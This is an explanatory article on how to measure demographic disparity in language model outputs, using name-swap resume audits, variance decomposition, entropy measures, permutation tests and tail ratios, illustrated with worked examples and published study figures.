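# Measuring demographic disparity in language model outputs: variation within and across groups, and differences in the extremes

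## What does an audit compare when only the name in a prompt changes?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in response to a prompt. Employers use them to screen job applicants, summarize resumes and recommend whom to interview. A demographic disparity is a difference in outputs according to the race, gender or other group a person appears to belong to, and a bias audit tests for one. The simplest audit changes one detail in the prompt, usually a name, and compares the results. Most audits compare averages, such as the mean salary a model suggests for men and for women. Those averages can be equal even when changing the name greatly changes the output for a particular applicant. Detecting such changes, and distinguishing them from the normal variation in a model's responses to the same prompt, requires other measurements.

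The method comes from labor economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported the results of sending invented applications for thousands of jobs. According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received callbacks at a rate 50% higher than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

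Experiments on human recruiters mostly compare rates across many employers, because a recruiter who received one resume under eight names would notice. When a model handles each request independently, an auditor can run the same resume under every name on a list and compare the results for that one applicant.

### One resume, eight names

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of resume summaries written by four models from 2024, and readers can follow much of the arithmetic in its published tables. The researchers used one resume and one job advertisement to make eight prompts that differed only in the applicant's name. Each name signaled one combination of gender (male or female) and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). First names came from lists of forty per combination. Men and women of the same race shared a surname, such as Schwartz for the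 white names and Washington for the Black ones. The part of a prompt that signals a group, here the name, is called the demographic cue, and the eight outputs form a matched set.

Text can't be averaged, so the auditor has to give each output a numerical score. One score in this study is agency, meaning how far the wording presents the applicant as active and decisive. A classifier, a program trained on passages that people had labeled, assigns it on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight outputs give eight scores, which make 28 pairs to compare. Some audits can skip the scoring. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary in dollars, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had fourteen models answer yes or no on whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen.

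A name-swap audit measures the response to everything a name suggests. The prompts in a matched set differ only in the name, so better qualifications cannot explain a difference between their outputs. Race or gender may not explain it either, because names also suggest social class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names used in *AgentFairBench* and found that they conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, along with an impression of social class that tracked race.

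### Signed and absolute differences

Take two groups, A and B, and a pile of resumes. Resume *i* gets the score aᵢ under a name from group A and bᵢ under a name from group B. The signed difference is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive when the A name does better. The absolute difference, |dᵢ|, is the same quantity without its sign, so it records how far apart the two scores are and ignores who came out ahead. Here is an invented example with ten resumes:

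| Resume | Score, A name | Score, B name | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.47 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
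| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.44** | **0.44** | **0.00** | **0.126** |

Both groups average 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an audit that compares only averages would find no difference between them. But on resume 5 the A name scores 0.60 lower than the B name, and on resume 7 the B name scores lower by the same amount.

The mean signed difference is one group's average minus the other's, so it gives no information beyond those two averages, no matter how many resumes are included. The mean absolute difference is always at least as large as the absolute value of the mean signed difference, and the two are equal only when no two resumes have differences of opposite sign.

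The mean absolute difference is also limited, because it doesn't show whether the disparity is spread evenly across resumes or concentrated in a few. Suppose all ten resumes had differed by exactly 0.126, five in each direction. The signed mean would still be zero and the absolute mean still 0.126, but no score would have moved by 0.60. The two cases differ in their distribution, the whole collection of differences arranged by size, which percentiles describe. The 80th percentile is the value that 80% of the differences do not exceed. In the table it is 0.02, and the other two differences are 0.60. In the evenly spread version, every percentile is 0.126. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond some high percentile, and in the table it contains nearly all of the disparity.

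Real scores show a similar but less stark pattern. For Gemma, a small open model from Google, Nghiem and colleagues compared agency scores under Asian male and white female names. The mean signed difference was −0.001 and the mean absolute difference was 0.048. The 95th percentile was 0.278, so the scores differed by more than a quarter of the scale in about one comparison in twenty. This pair of groups is not typical, since it had the most frequent large differences of Gemma's 28 pairs. In one example they print from Meta's Llama, the same applicant for a chief executive post scored 0.08 under an Asian female name and 0.90 under a Black male name. The low-scoring sentence mentioned the "ability to direct staff", and the high-scoring one mentioned "staff management" and "fiscal accountability". Most people would probably think those phrases differ less than the scores do. Nghiem and colleagues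 read through the most extreme pairs and likewise found that modest changes in phrasing could produce large gaps.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) drew the same distinction between the two measurements for programs that rate how toxic a comment is. In one example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and the same sentence about Rihanna scored 0.69. One of the paper's measures averages the signed change in score that a name causes over many sentences. Another finds the range between each sentence's highest and lowest scores across all the names, then averages those ranges. On Reddit comments, some names raised toxicity by a little over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02, while the average range for a single sentence was 0.107. The range is larger partly because it uses only the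 most extreme scores among many names.

### The same prompt, run twice

A difference between two outputs does not by itself show that the name caused it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Eloundou and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT, which can store a user's name. Asked to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", it sometimes proposed projects in early childhood education and sometimes in electrical and computer engineering. When they tried the names Ashley and Anthony, the split between the two readings was close to even for one name and 95 to 5 for the other. When they replaced "5" with "some", the split became 95 to 5 for both.

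An auditor who runs that prompt only once per name can get different answers even if the name has no effect. If both names had the same even split, the two answers would differ half the time. If both had the 95-to-5 split, they would still differ about one time in ten (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095). A single pair of differing outputs is therefore very weak evidence that the name has an effect.

Keita and colleagues ran into the same problem with lists of recommended jobs. They measured overlap as the number of titles two lists share, divided by the number of distinct titles across both. In a small check on GPT-4o-mini with eight resumes, the top-five lists for male and female versions overlapped by 0.527. Two answers to the identical prompt overlapped by about as much, 0.517, so the 0.527 alone doesn't show a gender effect.

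Raw differences between names can also rank models in the wrong order, because some models' scores vary more even when the name stays the same. In the tables of Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's agency scores differ by about 0.08 on average between names, and Gemma's by less than 0.05 even for its most affected pair. But rerunning the identical prompt moved GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.079 on average and Gemma's by only 0.025. Changing the name therefore adds almost nothing to GPT-4o-mini's variation, while it nearly doubles Gemma's for that pair. The reruns differed even at "temperature 0", a setting that makes a model take its likeliest next word. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that this setting does not remove chance altogether, although Gao and colleagues treat it as if it does.

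### Favoring one group, or neither

A directional disparity is a difference that consistently favors one group over another. Symmetric instability, a term from Nghiem and colleagues, means large differences that favor each group about equally often.

In an audit by Keita and colleagues, five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 resumes, with each model playing two kinds of recruiter. When the models considered the entire profile, the male version had the higher mean estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, although the estimates for a single resume could favor either version. The versions differed in more than the name, since male ones carried adjectives such as "decisive" and female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". In a follow-up that held this wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate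 in three of four models for one recruiter role, but in only one of four for the other.

The yes-or-no decisions collected by Gao and colleagues include both patterns. Their tables count the pairs in which only one of two otherwise identical candidates got a yes:

| Model | Groups compared | Pairs | Yes only for the first group | Yes only for the second group | Share of pairs that split | Gap in points |
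|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, Black | 24,024 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | White, Black | 24,024 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Male, female | 48,048 | 1,873 | 1,886 | 7.8% | −0.03 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, is the only one of the three models that has a problem when judged by the gap, but it also has the smallest share of split decisions. For the two newer models, more than 7% of pairs split, but the gap is small because splits in opposite directions cancel almost completely.

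That 7% can't be attributed to names, because chance also produces a signed mean near zero and an absolute mean well above it, and the audit has no reruns of the same prompt to compare against. The main difficulty with symmetric instability as a finding is that nobody can distinguish it from noise without a measure of ordinary variation.

Group-based definitions of fairness require equal outcomes across groups, so a model can meet them even if changing the name changes individual decisions, as long as those changes cancel out. Counterfactual fairness compares each individual with a copy that differs only in the sensitive attribute. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) requires the output to be the same for both. Read literally, this definition fails any model whose answers vary by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026)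 requires only that each outcome be equally likely for both. Under this definition, changes that are equally common in both directions reflect a real effect of names only if a name raises an applicant's chances on some resumes and lowers them on others. Testing for this requires more than one output per name on each resume.

The two patterns can also occur separately. Morla and colleagues found a small but consistent shift in four of their hiring tests, with white male names scoring lowest. In two other tests, the scores spread widely across groups in no consistent order. They put little weight on those two results because their estimates of ordinary variation were unstable.

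Audits usually report a gap in mean scores or in selection rates, the share of each group that gets a yes. The four-fifths test used by US regulators, for example, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Vohra and Ravikiran tested 36 differences in averages in five recent models, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also reports no overall score difference linked to names, but notes that differences may remain for particular combinations of model and job. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which removes chance variation but also any real effects that occur in both directions. All of these summaries measure whether one group does better overall, but they discard the pairing between outputs from prompts that differ only in the name,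 so they don't show whose output changed or by how much.

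## How is variation between groups set against variation within them?

Researchers can judge the differences between names by comparing them with the spread among outputs for one name. Analysis of variance, a statistical method about a century old, makes this comparison using squared differences. Researchers have proposed several closely related methods for language models.

### Splitting the variance

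The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In this invented example, a model scores one resume four times under each of two names:

| Name | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The law of total variance splits the variance of all eight scores into two parts:

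Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

Here Y is the score, G is the name and E stands for an average. The total variance equals the average variance within each name plus the variance of the names' means. Within each name, the average squared distance from that name's mean is 0.0125. The two means each lie 0.125 from the overall mean of 0.575, so the variance of the means is 0.0156. The sum, 0.0281, is the variance of the eight scores.

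The share of variance explained, η², is the between-name part divided by the total, or 0.0156 / 0.0281 = 0.56. With two names and eight outputs, η² would average 0.14 by chance even if the names had no effect, because it can't be negative.

The F ratio allows for chance by dividing each sum of squared distances by its degrees of freedom, the number of distances that are free to vary. The sum between names is 0.125 with one degree of freedom, and the sum within names is 0.10 with six (eight scores minus two means), so F = 0.125 / (0.10 / 6) = 7.5. If the names had no effect, the top and bottom of that fraction would have the same expected value, and for normally distributed scores F would be 7.5 or more about 3% of the time.

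The intraclass correlation estimates how strongly two outputs for the same name resemble each other. With *n* outputs per name, it is the numerator of F minus the denominator, divided by the numerator plus *n* − 1 times the denominator. For the values in the table, this is (0.125 − 0.0167) / (0.125 + 3 × 0.0167) = 0.62. The calculation treats the names as a sample from a larger set, which suits the first names in the resume audit by Nghiem and colleagues better than it suits a fixed list of racial groups.

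F grows with the amount of data, while η² and the intraclass correlation barely change. With forty runs per name and the same means and spread, F would rise from 7.5 to 75, but η² would be 0.49 and the intraclass correlation 0.65. A large F is therefore evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference is big.

Real audits use many resumes, and some resumes score much higher than others under any name. The auditor has to remove that variation first, by comparing scores within each matched set or by giving every resume its own term in the statistical model. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms in language model outputs, similarly treats each risk score as the sum of an overall mean, a language model effect, a prompt effect and a remainder, and finds that prompts account for more of the variance than language models do.

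### The same comparison in pairs

Name-swap audits usually compare outputs two at a time. Suppose scores have standard deviation *s* under every name, and the mean under name A is higher than under name B by *d*. Two outputs for the same name have a mean squared difference of 2*s*², because each contributes its own variance. For two outputs with different names, the gap between the means adds *d*². The variance ratio is therefore

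(2*s*² + *d*²) / 2*s*² = 1 + *d*² / (2*s*²)

With *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3, the ratio is about 1.06. A gap of a tenth of the scale raises the mean squared difference by less than 6%, and a typical difference (the square root of that mean) rises from 0.42 to 0.44. An auditor looking at pairs would hardly notice the gap, but it is easy to find in the averages. With 200 outputs per name, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.03, so a gap of 0.1 is more than three standard errors from zero.

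The pairwise ratio is more useful when the effect of a name varies from resume to resume. If the auditor compares only outputs for the same resume, *d*² becomes the average of the squared effects, which equals the square of the average effect plus the variance of the effects. A name that adds 0.1 on half the resumes and subtracts 0.1 on the other half leaves the group means equal but still gives a ratio of 1.06. The ratio rises both when the effects favor one group and when they cancel out, so the auditor needs the mean signed difference to tell the two cases apart.

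In the table above, the mean squared difference is 0.0875 for the 16 pairs with different names and 0.0333 for the 12 pairs with the same name, a ratio of 2.6. For two names with *k* outputs each, this ratio always equals 1 + (F − 1)/*k*. Comparing pairs therefore adds no information beyond F, even though there are 28 pairs and only eight outputs.

### Equal means, unequal spread

Now suppose that scores average 0.50 for both groups, but the standard deviation is 0.05 under A names and 0.15 under B names. The mean squared difference is 0.005 between two A outputs, 0.045 between two B outputs, and 0.025 between an A output and a B output. The two within-group figures also average 0.025, so the variance ratio is 1. But if scores are normally distributed and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.65, about 16% of applicants with B names get an interview, compared with about 0.1%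 of those with A names. If the cutoff is 0.35 instead, almost all applicants with A names pass and about 16% of those with B names fail.

A measure from work on fair regression does register this. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, start from the squared distance that scores would have to move for every group to have the same distribution. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, that distance is the sum of two terms:

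Var(E[f | S]) + Var(√Var(f | S))

Here *f* is the score and S is the group. The first-moment disparity is the variance of the group means, and the second-moment disparity is the variance of the group standard deviations. With equal-sized groups, the example above has a first-moment disparity of zero and a second-moment disparity of 0.0025. A gap of 0.10 between the group means would produce a first-moment disparity of the same size.

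The second term can matter in practice. Tierny and colleagues predicted blood pressure for more than 130,000 intensive-care patients and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of predictions for different ethnic groups. The gap was 0.15 before correction, 0.13 after an earlier correction that assumes equal feature variances across groups, and 0.03 after their own correction, which also equalizes spread. They derived the split for linear models, though. With other score distributions, two groups can have the same mean and standard deviation but still differ in their extremes.

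Language models can also produce different amounts of variety for different groups. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) analyzed 52,000 short texts, such as stories and biographies, that GPT-3.5 wrote about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar texts from the same prompt were. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* raises a related problem with accuracy scores, which can be equal across groups even when the model is more confident about one of them.

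When outputs are categories, such as yes and no, entropy can replace variance, and it also splits into a within-group and a between-group part. Entropy is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, and their average, 0.72, is the within-group part. The pooled answers (75% yes) have an entropy of 0.81. The difference between 0.81 and 0.72 is the between-group part, 0.09. It is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.

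Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, apply both kinds of measure, entropy within subgroups and divergence between them, to differences in phrasing. They had one model rewrite questions as if a white or Black man or woman were asking, and a second model, OpenThinker2-7B, answer them. For questions about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they report:

| Supposed asker | Accuracy | Variability of answers (entropy) |
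|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| White man | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Black man | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The largest divergence between subgroups on this task was 0.16, and taking a majority vote over several rewordings reduced it to about 0.09. On open-ended prompts without correct answers, removing demographic cues cut the largest divergence from 0.28 to 0.22.

The rewriting itself may explain some of these differences. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the version for a Black woman opens with "Hey girl" and still contains the rewriting model's refusal to continue, so it differs from the other prompts in much more than dialect. They also don't report the divergence between two samples from the same subgroup, so it is unclear how much of the 0.16 would arise by chance.

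### Bias, volatility and the variance they leave out

An earlier method, from *Bias and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), separates a model's average lean from its inconsistency. It puts occupations into sentence templates taken from Wikipedia and records the probability that the model continues with a male or a female word. The stereotype score is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of a male word, and runs from −1 (always female) to 1 (always male). For each occupation, total risk is the mean absolute score across templates, bias risk is the absolute value of the mean score, and volatility risk is total risk minus bias risk.

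In an example from slides by Liu and colleagues, a model chose a female word with 88% probability after "The nurse found that" and a male word with 97% probability after "The nurse announced that". The stereotype scores are −0.76 and +0.94, respectively. With the two sentences weighted equally, total risk is 0.85, of which bias risk is only 0.09 and volatility risk is 0.76.

Across twelve models, most of them small by current standards, bias risk was far larger than volatility risk. Volatility made up 0.001 of T5's total risk of 0.870 and 0.076 of ALBERT's 0.329, the highest volatility risk of the twelve. Liu and colleagues conclude that bias is the main source of discrimination risk, but their definition makes that result likely. The mean absolute score exceeds the absolute mean only if some templates lean male and others female. A model that chose a male word with 55% probability in one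 sentence and 99% in the next would have a volatility risk of zero.

This also complicates the finding that the chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained on human feedback, had lower bias risk and higher volatility risk than the base versions. As the average lean moves toward zero, more templates fall on the opposite side of zero, so volatility risk can rise even if the variance across templates stays the same.

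Yang (2025), in *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, uses variance directly. This framework, BDSU, applies the law of total variance repeatedly to divide discrimination risk into bias (a systematic error across all groups), disparity (variance between groups), sensitivity (variance between contexts) and uncertainty (randomness in the output). For a score Y with a fair value y*, a group G and a context C, the squared-error version is

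E[(Y − y*)²] = (E[Y] − y*)² + Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(E[Y | G, C] | G)] + E[Var(Y | G, C)]

with the four terms in the same order.

The split is exact, but these four numbers are not enough for a name-swap audit. If the context is the resume, one model might score resume 1 at 0.3 under an A name and 0.7 under a B name, and resume 2 at 0.7 and 0.3. A second model might ignore the names and score resume 1 at 0.3 and resume 2 at 0.7 under either name. Both models have zero disparity and a sensitivity of 0.04, and their other two components also match, even though the first reverses the order of the applicants when their names change. Comparing scores for the same resume under different names distinguishes the two models.

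### Comparing whole texts

Reducing a text to one score can hide differences in what it says. Nghiem and colleagues also compared the words in their summaries directly. For all four models, summaries with different names shared slightly fewer words than reruns with the same name, though two texts can make the same point in different words.

FiSCo (Fine-grained Semantic Comparison) compares claims instead. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to break each of two responses into separate claims and check whether the other response supports each one. The similarity score is the share of claims from both responses that are supported. By default, a contradiction lowers the score no more than an omission does. On 383 comparisons judged by people, this measure agreed with the human judgment 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the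 best alternative.

To test for bias on a question, researchers collect *k* responses for each of two groups. This gives *k*² pairs of responses from different groups and *k*(*k* − 1) pairs from the same group. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, to check whether the average similarity differs between the two sets of pairs.

A test of the full FiSCo procedure used sets of ten responses, two sets from one persona and one from another, and the method had to identify which sets differed. Its agreement with the correct answer was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the next-best method and about 0.50 for a measure of toxicity. But the personas differed in more than gender. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of experience. The test therefore shows that FiSCo can detect a difference between personas, but not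 how well it detects an effect of gender alone.

Xu and colleagues then applied the test to nine models from 2024 or earlier. The share of questions with a significant difference ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race. A test at the 0.05 level can flag up to 5% of questions even if no real differences exist, so the lowest figure is not evidence of bias.

### Many pairs from few responses

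With ten responses per group, FiSCo's test treats 190 similarities as independent observations, although they come from only 20 responses. One odd response lowers all 19 similarities that involve it. The usual concern is that such overlap makes a test understate uncertainty by counting the same evidence many times.

For FiSCo the overlap has the opposite effect when the groups don't differ. Let ρ be the correlation between two similarities that share a response. If all 2*k* responses are independent draws from the same distribution, adding up the covariances gives

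true variance of the difference in means = (1 − 2ρ) × the variance the test assumes

Since ρ lies between 0 and 0.5, the test assumes at least as much variance as there is. An unusual response lowers the average similarity between groups and the average within groups by about the same amount, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of its influence. The p-values are still approximate, because the difference in means doesn't follow the distribution that the t-test assumes. The cancellation fails if one group has more responses than the other, or if the groups differ and the auditor wants a margin of error for the size of the difference.

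The worry about treating pairs as independent is justified when a study compares the similarity within one group with the similarity within another, as Lee and colleagues do. The two groups have no texts in common, so the dependence between pairs does not cancel out. Each prompt in Lee and colleagues' study produced 500 texts and therefore 124,750 pairs, and they test differences with about 13 million degrees of freedom. If ρ is the correlation between the similarities of two pairs that share a text, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of √(1 + 2 × 498 × ρ), which is about 22 at the highest possible ρ. The racial differences would still be significant at that value, although the test statistic for texts about African Americans would fall from 509 to 23. The gap between texts about African American men and women is much less secure, because its statistic of 10.8 would drop below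 the usual threshold of 1.96 if ρ were only 0.03.

A permutation test avoids these calculations. The auditor computes the difference between across-group and within-group similarity, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels over the responses and recomputes the difference, without generating new model outputs. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Shuffling doesn't change the similarity between any two responses, so the overlap between pairs is the same in every shuffle.

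The eight scores in the table can be divided between the two names, four each, in 70 ways, and four of these produce a gap between the means at least as large as the observed 0.25. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057, compared with 0.034 from the F test, which assumes normal scores. With so few outputs, the p-value could not have been below 2/70, or 0.029. Ten outputs per name would allow 184,756 assignments, which makes much smaller p-values possible.

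When an audit uses matched sets, the shuffling has to stay within each set so that differences between resumes don't affect the result. Nghiem and colleagues shuffled this way 1,000 times to test whether names changed the length of the summaries, using the variance of the eight groups' mean lengths as the statistic. All four models showed statistically significant differences, but the largest was only 0.71 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in summaries that averaged about 102. The test could detect such trivial differences because there were more than 900,000 summaries.

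Their statistic depends only on group means, so it can't detect symmetric instability. Using the average absolute difference between names instead wouldn't help if each name has only one output per set, because shuffling eight names over eight outputs leaves the same 28 absolute differences. The test needs at least two runs per name, which Nghiem and colleagues have. An auditor could then shuffle all sixteen outputs for a resume and check whether outputs with the same name are closer together than expected by chance. This assumes the two runs are interchangeable.

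### Why a variance ratio can't locate the disparity

Like the mean absolute difference, a variance ratio can be the same whether a disparity is spread evenly across resumes or concentrated in a few. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 when the same prompt is repeated. One model adds 0.05 to every score under an A name. Another adds 0.50 to the A-name score for one resume in a hundred and nothing for the rest. Both models have a mean squared effect of 0.0025 and a variance ratio of 1.5.

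Again assuming normally distributed scores, about 2 in 100,000 differences between reruns of the same prompt are larger than 0.30. Between names, the rate is about 2 in 10,000 for the model with the uniform shift and 1 in 100 for the model with the rare large shift. The tail ratio is the across-group rate divided by the within-group rate, which is about 9 for the first model and about 450 for the second.

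## How are unusually large differences counted and compared?

Nghiem and colleagues used the tail ratio to look for rare, large differences in resume summaries. Because they ran every prompt twice, an auditor can compare each summary with a rerun under the same name and with summaries under the other seven names.

### Building the resumes and summaries

Nghiem and colleagues built their synthetic resumes from job histories in OpenResume, a dataset derived from anonymized real resumes. They filled in the duties with task descriptions copied from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each job lists one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social task. Every applicant has a bachelor's degree. The resumes are based on 1,073 career histories covering 232 job titles. Most histories come in five versions that list different tasks for the same jobs, for a total of 5,118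 resumes.

The researchers then searched Indeed, LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter for each applicant's most recent job title and kept three closely matching postings. Four models summarized every combination of resume, posting and name twice: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (32 billion). This produced 5,118 resumes × 3 postings × 8 names × 2 runs × 4 models = 982,656 summaries.

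The prompt asked for exactly four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only facts from the resume, and the fourth had to explain how that experience fitted the job. Models also had to leave out the name and write "the applicant" and "they" instead. The models left out the first name in 99.6% of summaries, so any effect of the name on a recruiter would almost always have to come through the wording.

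The researchers discarded summaries that had the wrong number of sentences or mentioned the name, and kept only complete matched sets of eight, which left 928,568 summaries. The first check removed nearly the same share of summaries from each of the eight groups, between 4.03% and 4.10%.

### Scoring the fourth sentence

The tail analysis covers only the fourth sentence, which received one score for agency and one for subjectivity. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) defines agentic language as language that presents a person as speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks. Communal language, its opposite, presents a person as caring for others, helping and sustaining relationships.

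It is unclear which of two agency classifiers Nghiem and colleagues used. They call it the Language Agency Classifier, which matches the name of Wan and Chang's dataset, but they cite an earlier paper, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023). In that paper, Wan, Pu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite biographies in an agentic and a communal style, then trained a classifier to distinguish them. It was about 90% accurate on similar biographies. When Wan and Chang tested it on single sentences, it was only 66% accurate, compared with 92% for their own classifier. The difference matters because the resume study scores one sentence at a time.

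Both classifiers sort text into two classes, so the score is the probability that a sentence is agentic rather than communal, not a measure of how agentic it is. A small edit can therefore move a sentence with features of both classes from one end of the scale to the other. In one GPT-4o-mini example, a summary under an Asian female name mentioned project management and a "collaborative and innovative environment" and scored 0.97. The summary under a Black male name mentioned user consultation and "collaborative and communicative aspects" and scored 0.06.

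The subjectivity score comes from TextBlob, a free text-analysis program. According to TextBlob's *Tutorial*, 0 means very objective and 1 means very subjective. The program looks up words in a fixed list and averages their scores. Moro's *Counting Feeling* traces that list to 2,918 entries, whose scores two researchers assigned by hand or inferred from related words. Words that aren't on the list have no effect, and a sentence with no listed words scores 0.

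A single word can therefore change the result. Llama wrote two nearly identical sentences about an engineering applicant, one under an Asian female name and one under a Black male name. The first ended by calling the applicant's skills "key responsibilities of the role" and scored 1, while the second lacked that phrase and scored 0.

### From differences to a tail ratio

The calculation has four steps:

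1. Score both runs of every prompt and take the absolute difference between them.
2. Find the 95th percentile of those same-name differences. This is the cutoff, τ.
3. For two groups, take the difference between their scores in every matched set, and find the share of differences larger than τ in either direction.
4. Divide that share by the share of same-name differences larger than τ.

Each model has its own cutoff for each score. Each across-group comparison uses two outputs from runs with the same random seed, the number that initializes a program's random choices.

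Here is an invented example with twenty differences of each kind:

| Comparison | Differences in score |
|---|---|
| Same name, two runs (absolute) | 0.00 (eight times), 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Name from group A minus name from group B | 0.00 (six times), +0.01, −0.01, +0.02, −0.02, +0.03, −0.04, +0.06, −0.08, +0.10, −0.13, +0.18, −0.31, +0.36, −0.52 |

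Nineteen of the twenty same-name differences are 0.20 or less, so the cutoff is 0.20. One, 0.45, exceeds it, so the same-name tail rate is 5%. Three of the across-group differences (−0.31, +0.36 and −0.52) exceed it in absolute value, so the across-group tail rate is 15%. The tail ratio is 15 / 5 = 3.

With so few numbers, one rerun can change the ratio. If the second-largest same-name difference had been 0.35, only two across-group differences would have exceeded the cutoff and the ratio would have been 2. Nghiem and colleagues had at least 109,856 same-name differences for each model, so their cutoffs are much more stable.

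### The published ratios

The same arithmetic applies to the published figures for Gemma's agency scores under Asian male and white female names. The score under the Asian male name was higher by more than Gemma's cutoff of 0.169 in 4.6% of comparisons and lower by more than the cutoff in 5.0%, a total of 9.6%. Dividing by the same-name rate of 5% gives 1.92, which differs from the published ratio of 1.934 because the two percentages are rounded.

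Gemma has complete data for 14,582 combinations of resume and posting, each run twice, so this pair of groups has about 29,000 comparisons. About 2,800 exceeded the cutoff. If changing the name had no more effect than rerunning the prompt, we would expect about 1,460 to exceed it.

The results for all four models were as follows. The means cover all 28 pairs of groups and come from averaging the ratios that Nghiem and colleagues report for each group:

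| Model | Agency cutoff | Mean ratio | Highest ratio | Subjectivity cutoff | Mean ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.600 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Qwen | 0.282 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.333 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| Llama | 0.227 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 0.350 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| Gemma | 0.169 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.042 | 1.70 | 1.98 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratios are hard to distinguish from 1. If every comparison were independent, the standard error for one pair of groups would be about 0.03. It is probably higher, because many comparisons involve the same resume. With an error that large, the highest of 28 ratios would often reach 1.06 by chance.

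For the other three models, the increase is much larger and isn't limited to a few pairs of groups. The ten highest agency ratios run from 1.82 to 1.93 for Gemma, from 1.56 to 1.76 for Llama and from 1.41 to 1.51 for Qwen. The remaining 18 pairs average about 1.57, 1.38 and 1.27, respectively.

Hispanic and Asian names appear in many of the highest pairs, and Hispanic female names have the highest average agency ratio for both Gemma and Qwen. Black male names have the lowest or tied-lowest average in all four models. But the differences between groups are small. For example, Gemma's averages range from 1.60 for Black male names to 1.77 for Hispanic female names.

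A model's ratio can be near 1 even when its summaries are inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest ratios but also the highest agency cutoff, because its scores vary so much between reruns.

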